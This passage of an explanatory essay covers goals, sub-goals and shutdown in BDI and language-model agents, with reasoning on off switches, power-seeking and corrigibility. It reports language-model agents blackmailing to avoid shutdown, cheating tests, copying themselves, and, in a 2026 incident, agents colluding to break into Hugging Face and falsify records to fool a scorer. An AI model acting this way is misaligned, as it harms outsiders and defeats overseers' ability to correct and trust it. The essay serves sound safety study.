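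The answer can change if the designer also counts the harms that the switch prevents. Suppose half of the presses happen because the robot is about to run into a patient, so that blocking the switch causes a collision in one delivery out of 22. If a collision counts as a loss of $L$, blocking is worth $0.99-L/22$, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone once $L$ exceeds 1.98. The designer only has to rate a collision as badly as two failed deliveries. But counting harms in this way protects people only from those the designer thought to include.

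Many agents never make the comparison at all.

| How the robot finds its means | Does it block the switch? |
|---|---|
| Looks up rules in a fixed plan library | only if a rule it uses for deliveries contains that step |
| Searches for any plan that reaches the goal | it has no reason to, since a plan without that step also reaches the goal |
| Searches for the plan most likely to succeed | yes, if it has an action that blocks the switch and its model includes people pressing it |
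| Asks a language model for steps | possibly, and nobody can rule it out by reading a list of rules |

A classic BDI robot would keep completing 90% of its deliveries indefinitely. Its developer might have written a rule for locking the control panel while staff disinfect the robot, but a different event triggers that rule, so the robot would not use it during a delivery. A developer who adds a planner or a language model so that the robot can fetch the key to the hatch also makes it possible for the robot to lock its panel during a delivery.

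### What the theorem on power proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the convergence thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They use *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent's action, sometimes along with chance, determines which state comes next. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time. The theorem covers agents that follow an optimal policy in processes with a finite number of states.

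Turner and colleagues ask what an agent does under most reward functions, rather than under one. Suppose the robot's shift can end with it switched off or parked at the ward, the laboratory or the dock. It stays where it ends up, so only the reward for that last state matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four endings in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in six of them, so an optimal robot avoids being switched off in the other 18, or three quarters. If a robot that stays on has $n$ possible endings, the share is $n/(n+1)$.

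The theorem extends this to larger networks of states in which the options available after one choice include a matching copy of those available after another. The first choice is then optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) summarizes the result as showing that optimal policies tend to keep options open and stay alive.

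*Power* in this work is the value an agent could achieve from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the best of three endings averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. An appendix to the 2019 paper shows that optimal agents do not seek power by definition. In its example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal less often. Actions that lead to more power are more likely to be optimal only under the conditions the theorem sets out.

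The 2022 paper drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its result covers any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, and some others, provided that changing the goal can redirect the agent to many different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that, insofar as a trained policy optimizes the reward function it was trained on, it will tend to seek power for most settings of that function.

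Designers do not choose reward functions at random, however, so "most" refers to the number of possible functions and does not predict how any particular robot will behave. A designer could give the highest reward to being off whenever a nurse presses the switch. The theorem also does not cover harm to other people, who may lose nothing when an agent keeps its options open. And it has little application to a BDI agent with a fixed library. A new top-level goal can lead such an agent only to outcomes that its existing rules can reach, so the only relevant options are those the developer wrote in.

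### How far the convergence goes

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to work out which means a rational agent would favour if its ultimate desires were set at random. He found three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the three biases lend at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. Random desires would weaken Bostrom's thesis because an agent with such desires is as likely to prefer a future in which it is poor as one in which it is rich.

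That is a good reply to the claim that nearly any possible mind would pursue money and power. It helps less with a hospital robot, because the hospital sets the robot's goals. People give machines tasks, and machines need electricity and working parts to finish them. The gain of 0.09 from blocking the switch depends on that fact, not on anything about minds in general. Blocking the switch also leaves less to chance, and the first bias Gallow found is toward choices that do so.

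Sharadin raises a different objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to *promote* a goal, and he considers two kinds. On the first, an act promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. On the second, the act has to fit the goal in some way. He argues that neither kind supports a dangerous form of convergence. The calculation about the switch uses the first kind and states its baseline, which is leaving the switch alone. His objection applies mainly to the general thesis, which needs an account of promotion that covers every goal and every agent.

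Of the items on the list, goal preservation matters most to a designer who wants to change an agent's goals later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has given up a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. An open-minded BDI robot that drops a delivery when the nurse cancels it is therefore not irrational. But an agent can preserve its goals even if rationality does not require it to. If the robot still has the delivery goal and predicts that the nurse's next message will remove it, ignoring the message makes the delivery more likely, just as blocking the switch does. Gallow's second bias is a tendency toward this kind of goal preservation.

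### Sub-goals that have to fit together

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) question whether sub-goals are as dangerous as final goals. Their post, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, uses the example of a chef who bakes a cake because it helps to run a restaurant. A chef who cared only about the cake could wreck the kitchen to make it, but this chef has to keep the kitchen usable for the other jobs that serve the restaurant. After using some eggs, for instance, the chef has to put the rest where the other chefs expect to find them or say where they are.

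Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a sub-goal comes with unwritten constraints. Whoever pursues it should be predictable, make information about their work visible, and avoid making a wide range of other sub-goals harder. They think these constraints sound much like *corrigibility*, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it. By the same reasoning, convergence can be beneficial. Many jobs in the restaurant need clean plates, empty counter space and money, so a chef has reason to keep these available for everyone else.

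The compatibility filter of 1988 and the summary-information method already build parts of this idea into BDI designs. A hospital robot with either mechanism would not drain its battery on one delivery if that would make the next one fail.

In a reply to the post, Max Harms agrees that a sub-process is under pressure to resemble a corrigible agent. Pursuing money, for example, is fine until it undermines the ends the money was for, so whatever pursues those ends needs to be able to stop it. But he objects that the other chefs are working towards the same overall ends, and that the point about predictability and visibility applies only to them.

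The robot's delivery and its night patrol belong to one project, so each has to leave the other workable, but the infusion pump belongs to the ward's project. Unless the robot's top-level goals include the patient's treatment, the constraint does not extend to the pump's socket. It does not protect the nurse at the off switch either, because stopping the delivery is not a means of completing it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives a reason to expect compatibility among an agent's own sub-goals and among agents that share a goal. It protects everyone else only to the extent that the top-level goal covers what they care about.

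Fixed top-level goals also keep a sub-goal harmless only if it remains a sub-goal. For example, a chef who forgets about the restaurant but keeps baking cakes no longer has the restaurant as a reason to hold back.

### Goal drift

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time, in language-model agents. One form they looked for is *intrinsification*, in which an agent adopts a sub-goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective.

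In their simulation, a model manages a portfolio of shares for a fictional firm. The system prompt tells it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The available shares fall into two groups, so each purchase serves one goal at the expense of the other. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of the available budget that an agent puts into shares that fit its goal in an undisturbed run, and $\phi_e$ the share in the test. The drift score is

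$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

In the first test, emails and news articles urged the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to change. When the prompt only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with profit as the goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 with low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

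The second test concerns sub-goals more directly. The prompt gave the agent low emissions as its main goal, but told it to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a certain size, then return to low emissions and sell its high-emission shares. In 240 runs, some with added pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell in between, and these three models all drifted more the longer they had pursued profit.

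The agents more often failed to sell their old shares than to buy the right new ones. A BDI interpreter would still have the main goal on its stack, but it would not sell the old shares unless a developer had written a step for doing so.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If so, an agent that keeps buying profitable shares may not have adopted profit as a goal. Still, when asked for its goal at the end of runs that combined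 switching and pressure, GPT-4o mini named the wrong one or a mixture in a large majority of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one.

#### Newer models

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They also had these models take over runs in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted.

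| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | only GPT-4o mini drifted |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after it drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal every time; Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually drifted further |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini 10 steps after a 32-step sub-goal phase ended | only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within 10 steps |
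| Continuing its own run after the researchers reversed the goal in the system prompt | the GPT and Gemini models switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning; Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to |

It was much harder to persuade newer models to abandon a goal, but several of them copied bad behavior from the record of a weaker agent's work. In the third test, most models identified the right goal and bought the right new shares but kept the old ones. In teams where one agent continues another's work, the second agent may inherit a sub-goal that should have ended.

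The last test is the most worrying for designer control, because two of the models kept pursuing the old top-level goal after the researchers had changed it. The researchers edited the original prompt without drawing attention to the change, and left in place a history of the agent pursuing the opposite goal. A designer who sent a clear new message might have more success.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency department, where the agent was assigned the goal of putting insured patients first and pressured to treat the sickest first instead. An agent that gave in to this pressure would be doing what most people would want from a hospital, so a low drift score means only that an agent has kept its goal, whether or not that goal is good. The results in this setting were preliminary, and the effect of a drifting history depended heavily on the environment.

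### Harmful means to an assigned goal

An agent whose top-level goals stay fixed can still choose a harmful way to pursue them. Yufei He and colleagues tested language models for such choices in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran a larger test in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). It gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company, usually with a harmless business goal. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Either a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans or the threat of replacement could produce such behaviour. When the researchers removed both,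 the models did not resort to blackmail.

This fits the calculation about the off switch, since a model that no longer runs cannot pursue its goal. But Anthropic had written the story so that the model had few other ways to prevent the shutdown. The models may also have treated it as fiction. In a version that let Claude Opus 4 reason about whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. The high figures therefore show what these models could do when they had few other options, but are weak evidence of how often they would do it at work. All the models have newer successors.

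More recent evidence comes from tasks that nobody designed as a trap. METR, which measures how long AI models can work on their own, could not confidently judge the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often (Fortune, 2026). Cheating was a harmful means to a goal that people had assigned, passing the tests. The same model took part in a far more serious case in July 2026.

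### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. The test did not call for an attack on any outside company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies an unreleased research model as the main driver of the break-in and GPT-5.6 Sol as a lesser participant.

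The agents attacked Hugging Face to help them pass the test. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find agents stealing answer keys, but they had already found a way to work out the flag for any task. They believed an automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer so they could fool it.

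The sub-goals form a chain like those in a BDI agent's intention stack:

1. Pass the test, which OpenAI had assigned.
2. Satisfy the scorer.
3. Find out how the scorer works.
4. Get into systems that might hold the information.

The chain depended on a false belief. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent found the flag, so the intrusion could not have improved any agent's score.

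The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A single-minded BDI agent might have stopped, but these agents took greater risks the longer they reasoned.

#### Agents that left their own task

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them worked together on the attack. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access, information and other capabilities that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This behavior fits the convergence argument less neatly than if every agent had simply been maximizing its own chance of passing.

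Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would gather generally useful capabilities. But Cotra found agents helping others when it did nothing for their own task, and several volunteered for experiments that ended their runs early. An agent that valued staying in operation as a means to its own success would not have volunteered. For at least some agents, the group's project seems to have replaced the assigned task, which resembles goal drift more than careful pursuit of a fixed goal.

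Agents also took goals from one another. One agent paused after noting that its task did not cover what it was about to do. Another agent then told it to go ahead, giving it a six-minute deadline. These agents accepted outside requests much as a CANPLAN2 agent does, though no developer had designed them to.

The incident also counts against Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Within the group, many agents behaved like the good chefs in that argument. They shared what they knew, divided the work and held back when another agent asked them to wait, though some ignored such requests. Meanwhile, they were looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer. They cooperated only with agents that shared the project, as one would expect from Harms's objection.

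### Blaming the agents' goals or the company's decisions

*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the incident to the agents' goals. It argues that training on coding, hacking and similar tasks gives models goals based on success. A model may come to want to complete the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that succeeded in training, and to gain capabilities that help with tasks in general. The essay accepts as mitigating facts that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and that the test environment may have been faulty. It also grants that the AI was in a sense only doing what it was told, but replies that AI researchers have always expected misalignment to take this form.

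OpenAI's investigation supports part of this. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and training then reinforced this behavior. Some agents also recognized the problem while acting. One called an action against Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution."

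Others object to saying that agents have goals of their own. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue*, an expert named Buckley compares the models to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, says in the same article that models, unlike people, have no intent.

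Woodward's description is too generous to the agents, because the task was to use a specified weakness in a specified program. Whether Hulme's description is right depends on what "intent" means. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had it already had that outcome. By this definition, the agents intended to satisfy the scorer, since they continued after they had the flag because they thought the scorer required more.

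A better case for blaming people looks at what OpenAI knew and did. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, set out a sequence of decisions over 64 days:

- On May 26, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages, and did not shut anything down.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test could continue.
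- On July 5, another alert revealed a serious breach of an internal system. OpenAI put partial fixes in place and resumed the tests on July 7.
- From July 10 to 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 23, OpenAI shut down the research models, but it found one still running on July 29.

OpenAI replies that the leaders who handled the July 5 breach did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. That may excuse individuals, but the company's oversight still failed. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, similarly argues that stories about machines too powerful to contain lead to laws about kill switches, while the evidence shows that the company weakened its own safeguards and set up its containment badly. She would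 prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders.

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, finds both readings useful, drawing on a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the *intentional stance* means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims, while taking the *design stance* means predicting it from what the system was built to do. Salvaggio often asks what a model is trying to do, but thinks its designers must also ask where that aim came from. He argues that designers do not choose each output, but they do set the range of possible outputs and the conditions in which the model can act.

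The open gate explains how the dog got out, and OpenAI could have closed it in May. It doesn't explain why the dog was still looking for a ball when it already had one. The explanation for that must include the agents' belief about the scorer and their training to keep going until they succeeded. OpenAI was responsible for that training too, so tracing the intrusion to the agents' goals does not absolve the company. Nguyen and colleagues are right that people set the goals and the safeguards, but nobody at OpenAI chose the sub-goal of breaking into Hugging Face, which would not have appeared on a list of the goals the company had assigned.

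## How designers limit, check and withdraw an agent's goals

Besides assigning an agent's goals, a designer can restrict the means it uses, check its program before it runs, and build in a way to withdraw a goal.

### Limits on means

The simplest limit is a closed plan library. The hospital robot has only five rules, all for delivery and charging, and none includes unplugging anything, so it will not unplug the infusion pump, whatever it believes and however urgent the delivery is. This guarantee holds only while nobody adds rules to the library, and it covers the robot's steps but not their consequences. If the ward dock and the pump share a fuse, charging at the dock could still stop the pump.

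Developers can also use context conditions to restrict when the agent starts a plan, and failure conditions to restrict how long it keeps a goal. CANPLAN2 supports failure conditions, as do the Procedural Reasoning System, CAN and Jadex, according to De Silva and colleagues. Both kinds of condition are only as reliable as the agent's beliefs, and a context condition gives no protection if circumstances change after the agent has chosen the plan.

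People can add further limits while the agents are running. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, let a supervisor set policies for BDI agents that control trucks and helicopters in a simulated disaster. Each agent discards any plan that breaks a policy and chooses from the rest, but there may be no plans left. In one example, the supervisor has told the agents to take on medical emergencies involving more than five people. If such an emergency arises when every vehicle is busy, the only available plan is to ignore it, which the policy forbids. Myers and Morley therefore let agents change what they are already doing to make room for a recommended plan. When policies contradict each other, the agents drop some of them, so a supervisor cannot count on every policy holding.

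### Norms that an agent can break

A *norm* specifies what an agent must, may or must not do. Unlike a closed library, a norm can leave the agent able to take a forbidden step, so the designer has to decide how much weight the agent should give the norm.

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, added obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. Their agent starts from its observations and builds a set of conclusions, one rule at a time. It can use a rule if the rule's condition is already in the set and its conclusion contradicts nothing there, so a rule applied early can block later ones. The agent applies belief rules first, because an agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking. The designer chooses the order of obligations, intentions and desires, which gives six types of agent.

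Suppose the robot already intends to charge at the pump's socket and has an obligation to leave running pumps plugged in. In the order BOID, the obligation enters the set first and blocks the intention, while the order BIOD reverses this. Broersen and colleagues call any agent "social" if its obligations override its desires. The BIOD robot is social in this sense, but it still unplugs the pump. They accept that a social agent can violate an obligation if it intended otherwise earlier and does not reconsider. If the designer had entered the nurse's recall as an obligation, the BIOD robot would ignore the recall too.

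A later article, *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005), specifies the four components separately from the order that coordinates them. A designer could therefore change the robot's priorities without rewriting its obligations. But the order places all obligations either above or below all intentions, which is a coarse way to rank a hospital's rules.

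In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues describe ν-BDI, a system that responds to a prohibition by ruling out only particular ways of filling in a plan, whereas some earlier systems removed whole plans. In their example, a flood threatens area X, and the plan is to isolate X, evacuate everyone to area Y and send in emergency services from area Z. A norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. In the formal version of the plan, isolating X makes the next area unsafe, so that area may be a permitted destination when the agent chooses the plan but a forbidden one when the evacuation starts. By working through the effects of each step, the agent can reject that destination and keep the plan for others.

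The agent can still violate a norm if it cannot otherwise achieve its goal, or if the violation has a higher utility. Meneguzzi and colleagues see this as a strength because it leaves the agent more autonomy. For a designer, it means that the agent weighs a prohibition against the benefits of violating it. The method also assumes that the agent knows the effects of its actions and that the actions always succeed.

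Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, show how an agent can weigh a penalty of this kind. They turn each norm into an ordinary goal with separate plans for obeying it, for breaking it and for cases where it does not apply, so developers can use norms in existing languages such as Jason. In their example, a passenger on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. The agent compares the cost of a ticket with the loss of reputation and the expected cost of the fine, which depends on how likely the agent is to be caught. A penalty for unplugging pumps would likewise do little to deter a robot that expected nobody to notice.

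Some prohibitions are hard to express in this way. An agent can obey a ban on an action by not performing it, but to obey a ban on a condition, it has to foresee which actions would bring the condition about. Winikoff and colleagues point out that BDI platforms do not provide this look-ahead. The researchers' practical substitute is to ban the action that leads to the condition. A hospital could replace "never leave a pump without power" with "never unplug a pump", but the robot might still cut a pump's power by blowing a shared fuse.

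### Proving what an agent will try to do

A designer can also try to prove in advance that an agent respects its limits. *Model checking* explores every state that a program can reach and checks whether any of them violates a stated property. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues describe a model checker for BDI programs in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016). The checker runs the agent's own code, but replaces the outside world with a stand-in that can send the agent any combination of perceptions from a fixed list. If the checker follows every possibility and finds no violation, the property holds for all sequences of those perceptions, including ones that a tester might not think to try.

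Kamali, Dennis and colleagues applied the method to convoys of self-driving vehicles in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2017). One property they verified is that a vehicle never starts to join a convoy unless it believes that the leader has agreed. In the notation used earlier for persistent goals, this is

$$\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,\text{leader has agreed}),\ x\ \text{starts to join}\big)$$

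The number of possible inputs limits what such a check can cover. If each of $n$ perceptions may be present or absent, there are $2^n$ possible inputs at every step. Ten perceptions give 1,024 inputs per step and more than a billion sequences over three steps. A checker saves work by merging sequences that lead to the same state, but Kamali and colleagues still found that checking the agent code did not scale to the full system. They checked the agent code for the decisions of individual vehicles and used a different tool to check a simplified model of the whole convoy.

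The proof covers what the vehicle tries to do, given what it believes. A forged message could make it believe that the leader had agreed, and on an icy road it could try to stay in lane and fail. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues chose to verify decisions because nobody can model the physical world completely, whereas the agent's program contains everything that determines its choices. A hospital might use the same method to prove that its robot never unplugs a device it believes to be medical equipment. The proof would hold through any sequence of orders and breakdowns, but the robot could still unplug a pump that it mistook for a lamp.

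### Counting the ways an agent can run

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, considered formal methods not yet ready for real applications and asked whether testing could provide assurance instead. They counted the *paths* through a BDI program, the different ways it can run from start to finish. A tester has reason to try every path, because a plan that works as a first attempt may go wrong after another plan has failed halfway.

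Suppose that every goal has $j$ plans that apply, that every plan above the bottom level has $k$ sub-goals, and that the tree is $d$ levels of goals deep. If nothing fails, the number of paths is

$$n(d)=j\cdot n(d-1)^k,\qquad n(0)=1$$

The agent picks one of $j$ plans and can achieve each of that plan's $k$ sub-goals in $n(d-1)$ ways. If $j$, $k$ and $d$ are all 3, the tree contains 91 goals and 273 plans, and the formula gives 1,594,323 paths.

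Many BDI platforms also try another plan when one fails. At the bottom of the tree, suppose a goal has three plans with a single action each. The agent can succeed at the first attempt in three ways, after one failure in $3\times2=6$ ways and after two failures in $3\times2\times1=6$ ways. That makes 15 successful paths where there were three. The increase compounds at every level, as Winikoff and Cranefield's formulas show for this tree:

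| Levels of goals | Successful paths without retries | Successful paths with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 81 | about 519 billion |
| 3 | 1,594,323 | about 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

There are also about 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ paths on which the agent fails after trying everything, too many for any tester to cover a meaningful share.

Retries make the agent hard to test, but removing them would make it much less reliable. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, an agent with this three-level tree fails to reach its top-level goal 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% of the time with them.

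The exact counts depend on the assumption that the tree is perfectly regular and every plan for a goal is available, which Winikoff and Cranefield admit is unrealistic. They also warn that a successful path may not be correct. A traffic controller could achieve its goal by turning every light at a junction green. A tester therefore needs a separate description of acceptable behaviour, and cannot just check whether the agent reached its goal.

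Covering every path is very demanding. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeated the analysis for *branch coverage*, which requires the tests to follow each branch of the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. The same three-level tree then needs 6,391 tests, which is feasible. An ordinary program of the same size, with a typical number of error handlers, needs at most 1,801. The BDI program needed more tests in three of the four cases the paper compared, and fewer in the other.

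Software engineers generally treat branch coverage as a minimum. For the hospital robot, one test might have a charging dock fail and another might have the laboratory reject the badge. Together the tests would cover both branches, but they would not show what the robot does when both happen on one trip, as in the delivery example.

### Deleting a goal during execution

No amount of checking helps a nurse whose instructions have changed since the robot set out. Suppose the robot has called the lift as a separate intention and is driving to a charging dock so that it can make the delivery. The nurse cancels. In a typical BDI program, the following happens:

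1. The cancellation joins the event queue as an external event.
2. The interpreter finds a rule for cancellations and starts a new intention to carry it out.
3. That intention deletes the delivery goal. The interpreter removes the whole stack, including the charging plan on top and every sub-goal that the delivery had posted.
4. From the next cycle, the robot takes no further steps from that stack.

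Developers using Jason have to choose between two kinds of deletion, and either can go wrong. One command removes an intention without producing any event, so no failure rule runs and the robot may stand in the corridor with a tube of blood in its tray. The other makes the goal fail, so a failure rule can send the robot back with the sample. But developers also put retries in failure rules. In the delivery example, a failed delivery goal went back into the event queue, so that robot would respond to the nurse's cancellation as it would to an obstacle and head for the hatch.

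Some of what the delivery started lies outside the stack:

| What remains | Why deletion misses it | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| the drive to the dock | the interpreter has already sent the command to the motors | a command to stop |
| the lift call | it is a separate intention with no recorded parent | a rule that cancels the call |
| the sample in the tray | it is an object, not a goal | a plan for returning it |
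| a rule that creates a delivery goal whenever a sample is waiting | it belongs to the motivation library | a change to the rule or to the belief that triggers it |

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues proposed a more systematic remedy in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (2007). A designer can give each plan an abort method, which is a set of steps the agent takes if somebody calls off the plan. Their rules for the interpreter make the agent run the abort methods of a plan and its sub-tasks in a suitable order, even when several sub-tasks are running in parallel. The designer still has to foresee what cleanup each plan might need.

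Model checking could cover part of the withdrawal. A designer might try to prove that

$$\Box\big(\text{BEL}(\text{delivery cancelled})\to\Diamond\,\neg\text{GOAL}(\text{sample at laboratory})\big)$$

The formula means that whenever the robot believes someone has cancelled the delivery, it eventually no longer has the delivery goal. A robot that kept returning the goal to the queue forever would fail this check, but one that left the lift waiting would pass, because the formula does not mention the lift.

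All these difficulties come from incomplete programming. The classic interpreter has no step that evaluates whether the robot would do better to keep its goal, so the robot does not try to avoid the nurse's message.

### The shutdown problem

An agent that maximizes expected utility may have a reason to avoid the message. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions. The normal function, $U_N$, applies unless somebody presses the button, after which $U_S$ applies and rewards the agent for shutting down.

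Suppose the robot's expected value for an uninterrupted delivery is 0.99, as in the earlier off-switch calculation. If obeying the button is worth 0.5, the robot gains by preventing anyone from pressing it. If obeying is worth 1, the robot gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. The robot has no reason to interfere only if obeying is worth exactly 0.99, and the value required changes from job to job.

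Soares and colleagues examine a proposal called *utility indifference*, which recalculates the number automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent receives a correction in addition to $U_S$:

$$\theta=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed}]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed}]$$

The robot now expects 0.99 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working or to give a shutdown button to any other program it sets to work. If it noticed a loose wire behind its switch, and repairing it would lower the chance of a successful delivery by even 0.01, it would leave the wire loose. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour and passed it on, but none of the proposals they considered met all their requirements.

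The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that the problem has a more basic cause than the choice of numbers. He proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. One condition is that the agent's preferences are complete, and Thornley's proposal drops it.

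In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. A delivery robot trained this way would prefer making three deliveries before a noon shutdown to making two, but would have no preference between shutting down at noon and at three o'clock, however many deliveries it made in each case. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its actions affect the probability of an early or late shutdown.

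Suppose that blocking the switch takes long enough to cost the robot one delivery.

| Shutdown time | Deliveries if it leaves the switch alone | Deliveries if it blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 3 | 2 |
| Three o'clock | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary maximizer might still block the switch, because that makes the longer shift more likely. If the robot left the switch alone and shutdowns at noon and three o'clock were equally likely, it would expect to make 4.5 deliveries. If blocking the switch ruled out the noon shutdown, it would be certain to make five. Thornley's agent compares the figures within each row, finds blocking worse in both, and leaves the switch alone.

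Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where they could press a button to delay shutdown. Agents received less reward if they kept choosing runs of the same length. They learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose. This supports the training method in very simple worlds, where the agents had no information about people or switches outside the grid.

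Even if the method works for more capable agents, it protects only people's ability to turn them off. A nurse who replaces the delivery with a patrol does not change how long the robot runs, so a robot that values deliveries could still prefer never to receive the new order.

### What being in control requires

The shutdown literature asks whether people can stop an agent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever anyone does. Chin and colleagues give four requirements for control, which for the hospital would mean the following:

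- *Setting and resetting goals.* The staff must be able to order a delivery and later cancel or replace it.
- *A working control loop.* Someone or something must notice what the robot is doing, decide on a response and carry it out, again and again.
- *Requisite variety.* The hospital needs enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. If staff can only cut the power, they can stop the robot but cannot send the sample back to the ward.
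- *Sufficient goal alignment.* The sub-goals must serve the hospital's wider goals and not work against one another, as charging does when it stops a pump.

Under the first requirement, control includes being able to withdraw a goal. A hospital has lost some control over its deliveries if its robot completes every one, including those that have been cancelled.

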